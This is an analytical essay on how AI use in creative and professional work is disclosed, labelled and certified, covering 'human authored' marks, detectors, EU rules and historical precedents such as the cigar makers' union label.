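Sellers seldom volunteer that they used AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reports interviews with about 40 freelancers. The most common policy, which 39 per cent followed, was to disclose AI use only if the client asked, and 7 per cent would not disclose it at all. Clients rarely set written rules, though freelancers believed a client who disapproved could end the contract or demand a refund. None of the self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled carried a statement about AI.

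People who don't disclose their AI use do not necessarily think they are cheating. Some of the freelancers thought AI use had become so common that mentioning it would be awkward. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers that found similar reasons, such as respondents having decided for themselves that their use was appropriate. According to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), writers tend not to disclose AI use in cases where readers expect them to.

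Platforms that rely on uploaders' honesty therefore need another check. Wu and colleagues note that YouTube requires creators to declare altered or synthetic content and that Meta labels AI images, while X, Reddit and Bluesky have no compulsory scheme. Platforms that require disclosure usually also run a detector, and may remove a post or show it to fewer people if the creator hid the use of AI.

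Hidden marks don't rely on honesty, but they can get lost. Provenance data, a record of where a file came from and who changed it, is often stored as metadata, which a screenshot does not copy. A watermark is harder to lose because it is a pattern in the content itself. The European Commission's guidelines accept less robust metadata on its own only in special cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. For other systems, the EU's voluntary code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking.

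A surviving mark is good evidence that AI made a work, but a missing mark is weak evidence that a person did, because the file may have lost its mark or come from a system whose provider ignores the law. Yet labels on some works can make unlabelled ones look more genuine. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with Instagram posts. It helps photographers and people who hide their AI use equally. But an earlier study of labels on news, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that unlabelled falsehoods gained no credibility.

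Where people already suspect AI, a statement about its use can also reassure them. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* describes an experiment in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written the text when there was no statement. Including one ended the speculation and increased trust. Readers rated abstracts written by people and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. The increase in trust differs from the general finding that disclosure reduces it, possibly because the statements showed how much a person had contributed.

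### How it was made and how good it is

Labeling margarine honestly worked because one tub was much like another, so a buyer who had tried it once knew roughly what the word meant. "Made with AI" covers both a translation that a linguist has corrected line by line and one that nobody has read, so buyers cannot learn much about quality from the label.

A label that shows only that AI was used can discourage careful checking. Suppose half of all labelled translations have been carefully checked and are worth €90 to a client, while the other half are unchecked and worth €40. Clients who see only the label will pay €65 for either. If a check takes €30 worth of time, a translator who does it earns €35 after subtracting that time, while one who skips it earns €65. Some careful translators will stop checking and others will stop disclosing that they used AI, and either choice lowers the average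 quality of labelled work. If clients could see which translations had been checked, a translator who checked would earn €60 and one who didn't would earn €40.

Judgements of quality based on origin can also be wrong. Dibia cites a study in which readers preferred news articles they believed a person had written, even though readers who did not know the source rated the computer-written versions more credible. A label that leads people to choose the worse article does not help them find good work, though it does let them act on a preference for human writing.

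Someone who buys a memoir or a portrait may want a person to have made it, however good a machine's version would be, because its origin is part of what they are buying. A client who needs a contract translated mainly needs to know whether the clauses are right. A reader choosing a cheap thriller might care about both origin and quality, or neither.

The EU's rule for text on matters of public interest is unusual because it links the label to checking. A publisher can leave the label off if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance, including at least the facts, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system do the review is not enough, and any substantive AI change made afterwards cancels the exemption. The publisher should also make the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation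 easy to find.

A careful publisher therefore gains something from its care, unlike the translators in the example. A label on an AI-written article about a town council is a fair sign that nobody competent has checked it, and readers of an unlabelled article can hold somebody responsible for its errors. But the publisher decides whether its review was thorough enough, and readers cannot watch it being done. Unless national authorities inspect publishers, a careless one can leave off the label as easily as a careful one.

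## Can a "human made" or quality mark keep its value?

A mark keeps its value only while somebody can catch the people who use it falsely. Most of the "human made" marks that writers and musicians have adopted rely on the maker's word, which no reader can check by looking at the book. That makes the marks cheap to run, but people will have more reason to use them falsely if buyers start paying much more for marked work.

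### Four marks and their rules

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a mark called Human Authored in January 2025. The Writers' Union of Canada opened its own version in November 2026, in partnership with the Guild and Britain's Society of Authors. Press Gazette, a British magazine about journalism, puts a badge on articles that pass its AI checks before publication. In music, independent artists and record labels have begun to call their songs "Human-First".

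| Mark | AI use allowed | Who checks | Cost | What happens to cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Trifling amounts of text, spelling checks, very general brainstorming | The author declares; the Guild checks identity | Free to members, $10 a title for others | Breach of licence, removal from shops, possible damages |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Anything that generates no text, including outlining | The author declares | Union membership | The author has made a false legal declaration |
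| Press Gazette | Transcription, research, data analysis | AI detectors, then an editor | Publishers pay per use | An editor reviews the piece and can still publish it |
| "Human-First" | No agreed rule | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

The two book marks are certification marks, which a body other than the seller grants to works that meet a stated standard. Press Gazette owns half of its certifier, and musicians award the "Human-First" mark to themselves.

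The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows AI to compile an index or suggest a title, but a book loses its eligibility if AI has rewritten whole sentences. Letting AI develop the characters or plot goes against the spirit of the scheme, even if none of its words remain in the book. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* accepts research, brainstorming and outlining with AI. A novel that AI outlined could therefore qualify in Canada but go against the spirit of the American scheme, although readers would see "Human Authored" on the cover under either one.

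The Authors Guild does not vet books, because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. It gives each title a number in a public database, asks readers to report misuse and limits most authors to ten titles a year. It expects that enforcement could easily cost six figures. Members pay nothing and non-members pay $10 a title, so 10,000 paid registrations would bring in only $100,000. Members had certified about 5,000 titles when the Guild opened the scheme to non-members in 2026, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. Membership dues will presumably have to cover most of the cost of enforcement.

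Press Gazette built its system, Made by Humans, with the software company Flip-Pay. The software grades each piece as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human-made, according to AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026). *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 87 per cent of whom thought a human-made guarantee would raise readers' trust. Readers may think differently, since the respondents are the people who would sell the guarantee. Press Gazette believes it is the first news outlet to be independently verified as human-made, but Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*, notes that the outlet's announcement mentions no separate outside audit.

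Pangram, which checks the text, says it wrongly flags one in 10,000 pieces of human writing. That low rate protects honest writers, but the value of the badge depends on how much AI text the detector misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles contain AI text. If the detector catches 97 of them, as leading detectors did with plainly prompted prose, 0.3 per cent of badged articles contain AI text. If it catches three, as they did with text from a specially trained model, almost 10 per cent do.

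### Is a promise enough?

Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the AI music venture HeartMuLa, argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that a "human-first" label becomes less trustworthy as it becomes more valuable. Once listeners favour labelled songs, people whose songs do not qualify have a reason to use the label. Organic food has paid inspectors and customs officers protect "Made in Italy", but nobody can yet check "human-first" claims. Zhu wants a neutral body to define the term, as the Open Source Initiative does for software. Distributors such as DistroKid, which deliver songs to streaming services, would then ask artists to declare what AI had done. Artists who lied would breach their contract and could lose their account. But Zhu concedes that no detector is good enough to trust, so distributors would still struggle to identify false declarations.

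In The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), John Degen, who helped launch the Canadian programme, calls the declaration on his own crime novel a promise to the reader. He has years of drafts to back it up but no interest in having to prove he is human. He also objects to critics who run other people's books through detectors, and who he thinks have often picked on emerging authors of colour. The post's subtitle, "Look for the union label", borrows the old slogan of an American garment workers' union.

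The Authors Guild draws a comparison with publishing contracts, in which authors routinely promise that their work is original and publishers rely on that promise without checking. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an author who passes off AI text is much less likely to be found out than a plagiarist, because there is no wronged writer who can compare the two texts.

Buyers can trust a promise more when the person making it would lose more by lying. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, examined this with 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards. The price of a card depends on its condition, which buyers cannot inspect online. Sellers paid an outside company to grade the card in 4 per cent of listings, described its condition themselves in 33 per cent, and made no claim in the rest. Sellers with good reputations tended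 to grade their own cards, while expensive cards tended to get outside grading. A good reputation raised the price of self-graded cards but not of cards graded by an outside company.

Their model explains why. Suppose that good cards are worth V to buyers, bad ones are worth nothing and three in ten are good. A seller who makes no claim gets 0.3V. If a false claim would cost an established seller €50 in later business, lying about a bad card earns V − 50. The seller therefore stays honest as long as

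V − 50 < 0.3V, or V < €71

Buyers can believe an established seller about any card worth less than €71. Above that, some sellers lie, so buyers pay less for self-graded cards. If outside grading costs €20, owners of good cards prefer it once the card is worth more than €100. For a newer seller with only €25 to lose, the two limits fall to €36 and €64, so newcomers need the certificate for less valuable cards.

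A buyer discovers a bad card when it arrives, but a reader may never discover that AI wrote a novel. If only one false claim in ten came to light, the established seller's expected loss would drop from €50 to €5, and buyers could safely believe claims only up to about €7. Degen's promise is fairly convincing because he risks his name and career, but the same promise from a new pen name is much less so. The Guild's identity check helps because it ties each declaration to a real person, but outside grading works in the model only because the grader can recognise a bad card. Without an inspection, Human Authored is closer to a self-graded card backed by a legal penalty.

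### The cigar makers' label

In the mid-1870s, white cigar makers in San Francisco began putting a white label on their boxes so that smokers could avoid cigars made by Chinese workers. The Cigar Makers' International Union adopted a national blue label in 1880. The new label certified that a first-class workman who belonged to the union had made the cigars, and it condemned the work of prisons, "coolies" and tenement houses, where families rolled cigars at home. It therefore made claims about working conditions and race as well as quality.

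Smokers could not taste whether a union member had rolled a cigar, so the union label, like a "human authored" mark, made a claim that buyers could not check for themselves. The union could check it because its locals supplied the labels and its members sat at the workbenches, where they could see who made the cigars, as a Sheffield workman could see how his master made a knife. Nobody watches a novelist work in this way, so the union label is a good precedent for marking how goods are made, but a poor one for a mark that relies on the maker's promise.

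The union also had to deal with counterfeit labels, and courts at first disagreed over whether it could stop them. In *Weener v. Brayton* (1890), the highest court of Massachusetts refused to protect the label because the union did not sell cigars itself. Many states then passed laws against forging union labels. American trademark law now recognises certification marks, so the Authors Guild can own a mark for books that it does not sell.

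Some evidence suggests that the union label on cigars raised sales. Manufacturers asked for it and counterfeiters copied it, which they would have had little reason to do if smokers had ignored it. Spedden (1910), in *The Trade Union Label*, thought such labels worked best on goods that working men bought for themselves, and cigars fit that description. The label's effect on wages is harder to isolate. Union shops tended to pay more, but their workers were skilled and could strike, so they might have earned more even without the label.

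A modern experiment gives cleaner evidence that buyers respond to how goods are made. For *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira varied the labels on coffee in 26 American grocery stores. Sales of the two most popular bulk coffees were almost 10 per cent higher with a Fair Trade label than with a meaningless one. But when the price of the cheaper labelled coffee rose by 9 per cent, its sales fell by 30 per cent. A human-made mark might likewise win over readers choosing between two novels at the same price but lose many of them if the marked one cost more.

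The union's cigar label failed because buyers turned to other products, not because of cheating. For a long time the union refused to put the label on machine-made cigars. In the 1920s smokers bought cheap machine-made cigars without it, many other customers switched to cigarettes, and the union's membership collapsed. Even an honest mark protects jobs only if enough buyers care about it.

### What wears a mark out

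Suppose readers will pay €1 more for a novel they are sure a person wrote, and a typical marked novel sells 1,000 copies. If all other marks are honest, a false one earns an extra €1,000. If a cheat has a 2 per cent chance of losing €20,000, the expected penalty is €400, so cheating is profitable. As false marks multiply, readers pay less for the mark, and cheating stops being profitable only when 60 per cent of the marks are false and the extra price has dropped to €0.40. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected penalty would be €1,000, and cheating would not be profitable even at the start.

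The example assumes that plenty of authors are willing to cheat. Those who join such schemes often have strong views about AI, and many would not lie for €1,000, so a real mark could be abused much less than the one in the example. But the scheme is still small. The British version had registered just over 2,000 books by September 2026, according to Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, and few shoppers can have learned to look for the logo yet. The honesty of the first members is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the logo began to sell books.

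Certifiers can also weaken their own mark. A certifier funded by applicants' fees loses a customer whenever it refuses somebody. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The Guild has little to lose from turning away a $10 fee, but it would have to accuse its own members. In a similar position, the Sheffield cutlers refunded most of a fine.

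An honest certifier may still choose to reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows why a certifier without competitors would do so. Suppose sellers' work is worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and only the certifier can tell how good it is. If it publishes every score, its most profitable fee is 25. Sellers whose work is worth more than 50 pay the fee, and the rest sell uncertified at 25, the average value of their work. The certifier collects an average of 12.5 across all sellers.

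If the certifier instead gives the same mark to everyone who pays, and buyers assume the worst of unmarked work, marked work sells for the average, 50, and unmarked work for nothing. Every seller will therefore pay almost 50 for the mark. The certifier earns nearly four times as much, and buyers learn nothing about quality. If some work is so bad that nobody should buy it, the certifier earns most by revealing only whether work passes that low bar.

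Authors would feel pressure to buy a mark, even one that proved nothing, if many readers assumed that unmarked books were AI work. Edwards (2026), in *Proud to be a Human Author*, fears that readers will assume this about his books, even though he published them before 2020. Their publication date also prevents him from registering them in the British scheme.

Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. But buyers have to know what each certifier does, and "human made" marks are multiplying faster than most readers can learn about them. Books By People, in *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, offers to certify books for publishers and authors. VerifiedHuman has separate standards for writers, musicians, visual artists and voice actors, and Proudly Human has certified a management podcast. Both compare themselves to Fair Trade.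 Shoppers who don't recognize the badges can't tell which ones involve an inspection, so a strict certifier may attract no more buyers than a lax one. Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and instead wrote a duty to disclose AI use into a model contract, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

### Marking the method, the result or the person

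A human-made mark can have value even though it shows nothing about quality, since a bad novel qualifies if a person wrote all of it. Pelc points out in *“Human authored”?* that when technology makes one property of a product abundant, buyers often start to value another. Quartz made accurate watches cheap in the 1970s, yet mechanical watches now lead the world market by value. Demand for a human-made mark may likewise grow as machine prose improves, at least among buyers who care where a work came from.

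A client with a contract to translate would get more from a mark of quality. The mark would not depend on whether the translator used AI, so it would not lose its value when the tools improved, as the cutlers' hammer did once machines could shape good steel. But somebody has to test the work, and in the earlier example checking took €30 worth of a translator's time, a lot to add to a €100 job. An examination is cheaper because the translator takes it once, but it tests the person, who can still send out unread machine output after passing.

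A mark can certify who is responsible for a work, which avoids the need to detect AI or pay to test every piece. The International Press Telecommunications Council verifies the identity of news publishers, which then use a digital certificate to sign what they publish. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were among the first on its list (IPTC, 2024). A certificate is not a judgement of a publisher's editorial position. Readers can use it to trace a story to a publisher that is accountable for errors, so one outlet's bad work is less likely to hurt another's reputation. Forged signatures are also much easier to detect than AI text.

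This kind of mark favours people who are already known. AI CERTs, a training vendor, describes a badge for verified musicians that requires weeks of steady listening and a credible presence outside the platform, for example on ticketing sites. Reviewers reject profiles built around synthetic performers. Musicians who have never toured can offer press coverage or official identification, but a new songwriter still has to find listeners first.

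Canada's broadcasting regulator has combined the first and third approaches. It decides whether a production counts as Canadian partly by giving points for creative roles that people perform, and it does not ban AI. McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC signals human-first approach to AI in Canadian content certification* discusses how much AI a person can use and still keep creative control. Counting people in named jobs is easier than detecting AI text, but it doesn't show how much of the work they did themselves.

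For commercial translation, code and news, a mark showing that someone takes responsibility for the work therefore seems more durable than one showing that a human made it. For buyers who want work made by a human, the best available mark is probably a declaration from a named maker who has kept drafts.

### When a trade sets its own standard

A trade can bar people who do not meet its standard, rather than mark good work. *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) shows that a minimum quality standard can help a market where buyers cannot judge quality, because it removes the worst sellers and encourages better ones to stay. But a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high, because its members gain from scarcity as well as quality.

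Suppose 100 translators each sell one job at €100, and each could earn €40 doing something else. A stricter exam leaves 80 of them, who now charge €130. Of the €30 rise, €10 reflects better work on average and €20 reflects the shortage. Translators' total earnings above what they could make elsewhere rise from 100 × €60 to 80 × €90, a gain of €1,200 even after counting what the excluded translators lose. The remaining clients pay €1,600 more than the better work justifies, and 20 other clients go without. The country is at least €400 worse off, yet the profession would vote for the exam. Leland's model also allows for a profession that sets the standard too low, so whether the standard is too high or too low depends on the market.

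People who fail the exam do not get a vote afterwards, and a large share of them are newcomers. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared American workers on either side of state borders where only one state required a licence for an occupation. They estimate that licensing cut the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent on average. Some of the people kept out may have been incompetent, and the estimate does not separate them from capable people who could not afford the training.

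A voluntary mark does less harm, because people without it can still sell their work. But if buyers come to expect the mark, it can shut beginners out of the better-paid part of a market, so the conditions for getting it matter. The Authors Guild lets unpublished writers certify a manuscript, which they can then show to agents. The Writers' Union of Canada requires both a published book and union membership, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.
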